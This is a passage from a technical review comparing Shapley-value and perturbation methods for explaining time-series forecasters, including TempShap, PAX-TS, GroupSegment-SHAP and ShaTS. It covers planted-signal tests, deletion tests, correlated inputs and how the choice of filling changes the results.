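For a linear forecaster, one pair of orders is enough, because the squared error of a sum contains only terms for single cells and pairs of cells, and paired sampling is exact for such games. Zhao and colleagues confirmed this with DLinear, a linear forecasting model, on real weather data. One pair matched their reference values to numerical precision, while two independent orders had a relative error of 67 percent. For an LSTM on the same data, pairing reduced the error from 60 to 22 percent. It did not help a Transformer on exchange rates, where the error was above 160 percent with or without pairing.

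Timing is easier to estimate than individual attributions. Zhao and colleagues summarise it with a centroid, the average step weighted by the mean absolute attribution at each step. The weather LSTM's centroid was within 0.2 steps of the reference after a single pair.

### What each method recovered

*PAX-TS* (Kreuzer, Zdravkovic and Papapetrou, 2025), one of the competitors, does not use Shapley values. It nudges one time step up and down by 1, 5 and 10 percent, with smaller nudges to the neighbouring steps so that the series stays smooth. It then divides the change in the forecast by the size of the nudge and averages the results. It forms no coalitions and makes no random draws, and the computation it needs grows in proportion to the number of cells. Another competitor, ShapG, evaluates every coalition within a small neighbourhood of related cells.

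| Method | Centroid for channel 0 (correct: 9) | Centroid for channel 4 (correct: 17) | Ranks both channels highest | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TempShap | 9.4 | 16.4 | Yes | 0.5 |
| ShapG on cells | 9.7 | 16.3 | Yes | 23.6 |
| PAX-TS | 9.4 | 15.2 | Yes | 0.7 |
| GroupSegment-SHAP | 13.0 | 11.5 | No | 64.2 |
| WindowSHAP | None | None | No ranking | 0.2 |

Importance spread evenly over all 24 steps would have a centroid of 11.5, so stray attributions pull every centroid towards 11.5. Positive and negative attributions cannot cancel, because the calculation uses absolute values. TempShap's centroid of 16.4 for channel 4 would result if 11 percent of the channel's importance were spread evenly and the rest were centred on step 17. For PAX-TS, the evenly spread share would be 33 percent. Both methods found the signals, and a gap of about one step on one trained network is weak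 evidence that TempShap is generally better at timing.

WindowSHAP's results are missing because the version in this test used blocks of time that covered all the channels at once. The number of model calls implies eight blocks of three steps. Nayebi and colleagues' original algorithms give each channel its own windows. With three-step windows for each channel, WindowSHAP could have ranked the channels and placed both signals close to the right steps.

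### GroupSegment-SHAP: blocks of related channels

GroupSegment-SHAP, which Kim and Park published in January 2026, uses the data to build players that cover several channels over a stretch of time. The idea is that a model's evidence is often a joint event, such as price, trading volume and volatility all changing in the same week.

1. Measure how strongly each pair of channels depends on each other in the training data. The measure, called HSIC, also detects relationships that are not straight lines.
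2. Cluster the channels so that strongly dependent ones share a group. This happens once, and every explanation reuses the groups.
3. For each series and group, look for a point where the distribution of values before and after differs by more than chance would explain. Split the series there and repeat on both parts.
4. Treat each group within each segment as one player. Estimate the Shapley values from random orders, replacing absent values with channel averages.

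The method grouped neighbouring chest electrodes in heart recordings, and trading volume with an index of expected volatility in stock-market data. Across four datasets, it reduced the number of players by an average of 96.9 percent compared with treating each cell as a player. A heart recording went from 12,000 cells to about 32 players, and an electricity transformer series went from 672 to about 24. Even 24 players form 16.8 million coalitions, so the method still has to sample coalitions.

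This design fails the planted test. The test's values are independent draws from the same distribution at every time step, so step 3 of the method has no real change to detect. A group therefore tends to cover the whole history. When it does, every time step receives the same credit, and the centroid is exactly 11.5. The channels in a group also share their credit, so the method cannot pick out channel 0 or channel 4. More generally, the blocks follow patterns in the data, but a model may use only a few of the time steps in a block, or only one of two related channels.

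Kim and Park ran their own test with known answers, in which the signals filled whole blocks of related channels. They measured the overlap between the cells each method selected and the correct ones, with 1 being a perfect match. GroupSegment-SHAP averaged 0.403, the next best method 0.324 and Kernel SHAP 0.080. Kim and Park acknowledge that this design may favour their method. Each team's test therefore suits its own method, and the better choice for a real model depends on whether the model responds to particular lags or to episodes that involve several channels.

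There is better evidence that the choice of groups matters. In a deletion test on the electricity-transformer data, dependence-based groups scored 28.3, groups based on ordinary correlation scored 24.1, separate channels scored 22.1, and random groups scored 16.2. Random groups did worse than separate channels, so merging channels does not raise the score by itself.

The groups stay fixed even if the relationships between channels change. In a synthetic test where they did change, recomputing the groups for every segment took 1.7 times as long and raised the overlap only from 0.531 to 0.545, a difference well within the variation between runs.

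When Kim and Park changed the background in the test described earlier, GroupSegment-SHAP's attributions stayed similar on all four datasets. WindowSHAP and TSHAP were fairly stable too. Some of this stability would arise even with badly chosen blocks, because spreading one attribution evenly over a large block removes the differences between individual cells.

### Why the timings disagree

GroupSegment-SHAP was by far the slowest method in the planted test, although Kim and Park report that it was faster than TimeSHAP in other tests. On the electricity-transformer data, it was on average 3.38 times as fast, and its advantage grew from 2.3 times with 10 model queries to 4.2 times with 50. On heart recordings, it took 2.4 seconds and TimeSHAP took 29.7.

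Kim and Park report seconds per series, while the table from the planted test gives totals for all the series explained. TempShap's total of about 111,000 model calls corresponds to 96 series at 1,158 calls each, and dividing its total time by 96 gives about 5 milliseconds per series. If GroupSegment-SHAP explained the same 96 series, its 64.2 seconds come to 0.67 seconds per series, not far from the 0.47 seconds that Kim and Park measured with 50 queries.

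The papers also compare against different methods. TimeSHAP's software is slow per query, while TempShap ran a small network very quickly on a graphics processor. According to Zhao and colleagues, GroupSegment-SHAP made only about 800 model calls in total and spent most of its time on grouping and segmentation.

The order could reverse with a slower model. Chronos-2, the large forecaster from an earlier section, took 65.6 milliseconds per prediction. At that speed, 1,158 calls made one after another would take 76 seconds, and 50 calls would take about 3 seconds. The time spent on grouping would then hardly matter.

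### Groups fixed in advance

Experts can also define the groups in advance. In *ShaTS*, Franco de la Peña, Perales Gómez and Fernández Maimó (2025) offer players that each cover one time step, one sensor or one industrial process. They tested these on a small working water-treatment plant with 44 active sensors and actuators, where researchers had staged cyberattacks. An LSTM processed ten seconds of data at a time and detected 21 of the 28 attacks in the test data.

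ShaTS ranked the attacked device first in 14 of the 21 cases. Kernel SHAP, with attributions computed per cell and then summed for each device, did so in six. Among the plant's six processes, ShaTS ranked the attacked one first in 19 cases and Kernel SHAP in eight. In one attack on a chemical sensor, ShaTS gave that sensor 91.7 percent of the credit, while the summed Kernel SHAP attributions gave it 17.8 percent.

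Part of this gain may come from less noisy estimates. Kernel SHAP used 3,428 coalitions for 690 cells, or about five per cell, while ShaTS used 880 coalitions to estimate each device's value. The model also sometimes responds to a device other than the one attacked. In an attack on an inlet valve, ShaTS ranked a water-level sensor in the same process first. This counts as a miss in the test, but it could be a correct explanation of the model.

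When Franco de la Peña and colleagues lengthened the input from 2 to 60 seconds, the time per explanation stayed almost constant because the number of players remained 44. But someone has to know the right groups, which is why Kim and Park left ShaTS out of their comparison.

### Two copies of the same signal

Forecasters often receive inputs that carry nearly the same information, such as readings from two thermometers on one machine. Zhao and colleagues built a dataset in which two channels are equally noisy copies of one signal and the other six contain only noise. They measured the pair's joint value, the accuracy lost when both copies are absent, and how much of that value each method credits to the pair. Leave-one-out, the simplest alternative to Shapley values, removes one cell at a time from the full input and records the change.

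| Correlation between the copies | TempShap | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 104% | 50% |
| 0.80 | 109% | 42% |
| 0.20 | 72% | 84% |

Suppose a model averages two identical channels, and both channels and the outcome are 2 units above their mean. With both channels, the error is 0. If one is replaced by its mean, the forecast is 1 unit too low and the squared error is 1. If both are replaced, the squared error is 4. Leave-one-out credits each copy with 1, so the pair gets 2, half of its joint value of 4. The Shapley calculation averages the credit a copy gets when added first, which is 3, and when added second, which is 1. Each copy therefore gets 2, and the pair gets the full 4.

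In this example, half the credit is missing because the error is squared. If the payoff were the forecast itself, each copy would add 1 in either order, and leave-one-out would also credit the pair in full. Leave-one-out does worse when either copy alone is enough to produce the same forecast, for example if the model uses the larger of the two readings. Removing one copy then changes nothing, so both get zero credit.

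At a correlation of 0.20, the results varied too much between the ten runs to distinguish the two methods. Shapley values also do not always credit the pair with exactly its joint value. When Zhao and colleagues computed exact Shapley values with whole channels as players, the pair received 347 percent of its joint value on average, split unevenly between the copies. Efficiency fixes only the sum of the attributions over all players, so negative attributions to other channels can offset an excessive share.

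Full credit is also wrong for deciding which sensor to remove. *MinShap* (2026) gives an example in which a first variable influences a second, the second influences a third, and only the third directly influences the outcome. Once the third is known, the other two add nothing, but their Shapley values are still 1/3 and 5/6, out of a total of 3, because they are informative in coalitions that leave out the third. Leave-one-out gives both zero, which correctly indicates that either could be removed. For the two copies, it would correctly indicate that losing one does less damage than losing both, but its scores would understate what the pair provides.

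### Deletion tests on real forecasters

Zhao and colleagues next explained models trained on three real datasets: the weather station with 14 channels, an electricity transformer with seven channels (ETTh1) and eight exchange rates. For each dataset, they trained an LSTM, a Transformer and DLinear three times each, making 27 models in total. Each model forecast the next 24 steps of one channel from the past 24 steps of all channels.

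Their deletion test ranks the cells by importance using 24 test series and scores the ranking on 24 others. It replaces the cells with their averages, a tenth of them at a time, starting with the most important. After each step, it measures the model's remaining accuracy on a scale where 1 is the accuracy with all cells and 0 is the accuracy with none. The score adds up the drops in accuracy and gives early ones more weight, so it is higher when accuracy falls sooner.

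| Data | Model | TempShap | TempShap, ignoring signs | PAX-TS | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | LSTM | 1.12 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Weather | Transformer | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Weather | DLinear | 1.95 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| ETTh1 | LSTM | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| ETTh1 | Transformer | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| ETTh1 | DLinear | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
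| Exchange rates | LSTM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| Exchange rates | Transformer | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Exchange rates | DLinear | 1.82 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.91 |

TempShap beat PAX-TS for 24 of the 27 models and beat leave-one-out for 26. Two other ways of estimating cell-level Shapley values also beat PAX-TS for 24 models, so the advantage does not depend on TempShap's estimator. A sign test on all 27 results would overstate the evidence against chance, because three copies of the same model on the same data are not independent. On the averages in the table, TempShap won eight of nine comparisons with PAX-TS, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 4 percent of the time. The wins on ETTh1 are also tiny, probably because one channel dominates there.

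The results depended heavily on the sign of the attributions. When Zhao and colleagues ranked cells by absolute attribution, TempShap beat PAX-TS for only 14 of the 27 models. A signed ranking first deletes the cells that reduce the error and leaves those that increase it. The remaining cells can make the model do worse than it would with no real input at all, so a score can exceed 1.

A forecaster that extends the latest trend shows how this happens. It predicts the next reading by doubling the newer of two readings and subtracting the older one. Suppose both readings are 1, the next one is also 1, and absent readings are replaced with 0.

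| Readings kept | Forecast | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 1 |
| Older only | −1 | 4 |
| Newer only | 2 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 0 |

The newer reading gets an attribution of 2 and the older one −1. Removing the older reading from the full input raises the squared error from 0 to 1, so that reading helps the forecast despite its negative attribution. The signed ranking deletes the newer reading first, which raises the squared error from 0 to 4. This increase makes the explanation look very successful, but it depends on pairing a real older reading with an average newer one.

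### The same rankings with conditional filling

Zhao and colleagues then repeated the test with the same rankings but filled deleted cells conditionally, using the values that a joint normal distribution predicts from the remaining cells. The advantage reversed, with TempShap beating PAX-TS for only three of the 27 models.

| Ranking | Median score, average filling | Median score, conditional filling | Wins over PAX-TS, conditional filling |
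|---|---|---|---|
| TempShap | 0.931 | 0.097 | 3 of 27 |
| TempShap, ignoring signs | 0.901 | 0.269 | 17 of 27 |
| PAX-TS | 0.902 | 0.212 | – |
| Leave-one-out | 0.892 | 0.216 | 11 of 27 |

The trend forecaster's error depends heavily on the fill value. If successive readings have a correlation of 0.9, conditional filling replaces the deleted newer reading with 0.9 instead of 0. The forecast becomes 1.8 − 1 = 0.8, and the squared error falls from 4 to 0.04. Almost all of the error in the first version came from the implausible pair of an older reading of 1 and a newer reading of 0.

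On ETTh1, the fitted distribution reconstructed 22 of 72 sets of deleted cells less accurately than simple averages did. But that does not explain the reversal, because even without ETTh1, TempShap beat leave-one-out for only five of 18 models.

Conditional filling is not neutral either. If a ranking deletes every second hour, the remaining hours can restore most of the missing values, so the score stays low even if the model used all of them. The test therefore rewards rankings that delete information the other cells do not contain. TempShap computed its attributions with average filling, so a deletion test with average filling measures damage the same way the attributions do, while one with conditional filling measures something the ranking was not designed for. Zhao and colleagues did not test whether attributions computed with conditional filling would score highest under conditional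 deletion, and they leave rankings suited to that test for future work.

A win in a deletion test thus shows only that a ranking finds the cells that do the most damage when a particular substitute replaces them. This limit applies to GroupSegment-SHAP, which had the highest deletion scores on all four of its datasets, because both its explanation and its main test replaced values with averages.

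*A Deep Dive into Perturbations as Evaluation Technique for Time Series XAI* (2023) had already found that the best explanation method for a time-series classifier changed drastically depending on how values were replaced. In their synthetic tests, Baer and colleagues found only weak correlations between deletion scores and scores based on the signal's known location. Replacing values can also have little effect on a classifier. Baer and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark of 16 replacement strategies in which, for most datasets, no more than about 60 percent of the series changed their predicted class. Scoring against a planted signal does not require choosing replacement values, but it shows only whether a method works on signals of that kind.

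### Do some models favour recent inputs?

Recurrent networks might rely more on recent steps, because they read a series in order and can forget its beginning. Zhao and colleagues compared the centroids of the three model families on the real data. A higher centroid corresponds to more recent steps, and 11.5 is the middle of the input.

| Data | LSTM | Transformer | DLinear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 12.5 | 11.9 | 11.4 |
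| ETTh1 | 12.6 | 13.0 | 12.2 |
| Exchange rates | 14.3 | 11.5 | 11.5 |

No model family consistently favours recent inputs. The LSTM has the highest centroid on two datasets and the Transformer has the highest on the third. Most of the differences are smaller than one step, and each number comes from a single trained model.

The order of the models also depends on the filling. Conditional filling lowered the LSTM's centroid on exchange rates by 3.0 steps and raised DLinear's by 0.7. With all the reported shifts applied to the table, the LSTM has the most recent centroid on the weather data, the Transformer on ETTh1 and DLinear on exchange rates.

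PAX-TS gives a different impression of how often models focus on recent inputs. Kreuzer and colleagues examined six forecasting models on ten datasets and found that the last time step dominated the forecast in 24 of the 60 combinations. These forecasts were on average only about 4 percent more accurate than a naive one. The pattern appeared in all six models on a set of yearly series and in none of them on daily sales, so the data seem to matter at least as much as the type of model. Still, the recurrent model SegRNN showed it on seven datasets, more than any other model.

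On exchange rates, five of the six models depended mainly on the last step, including DLinear, whose TempShap centroid is in the middle of the input. The two studies trained their models separately and used inputs of different lengths. One measured the response to a small change in the input, and the other measured how replacing a value with its average affected the error. A centroid can also hide a pattern, since two equal peaks at the oldest and newest steps would give 11.5, the same as a flat profile.
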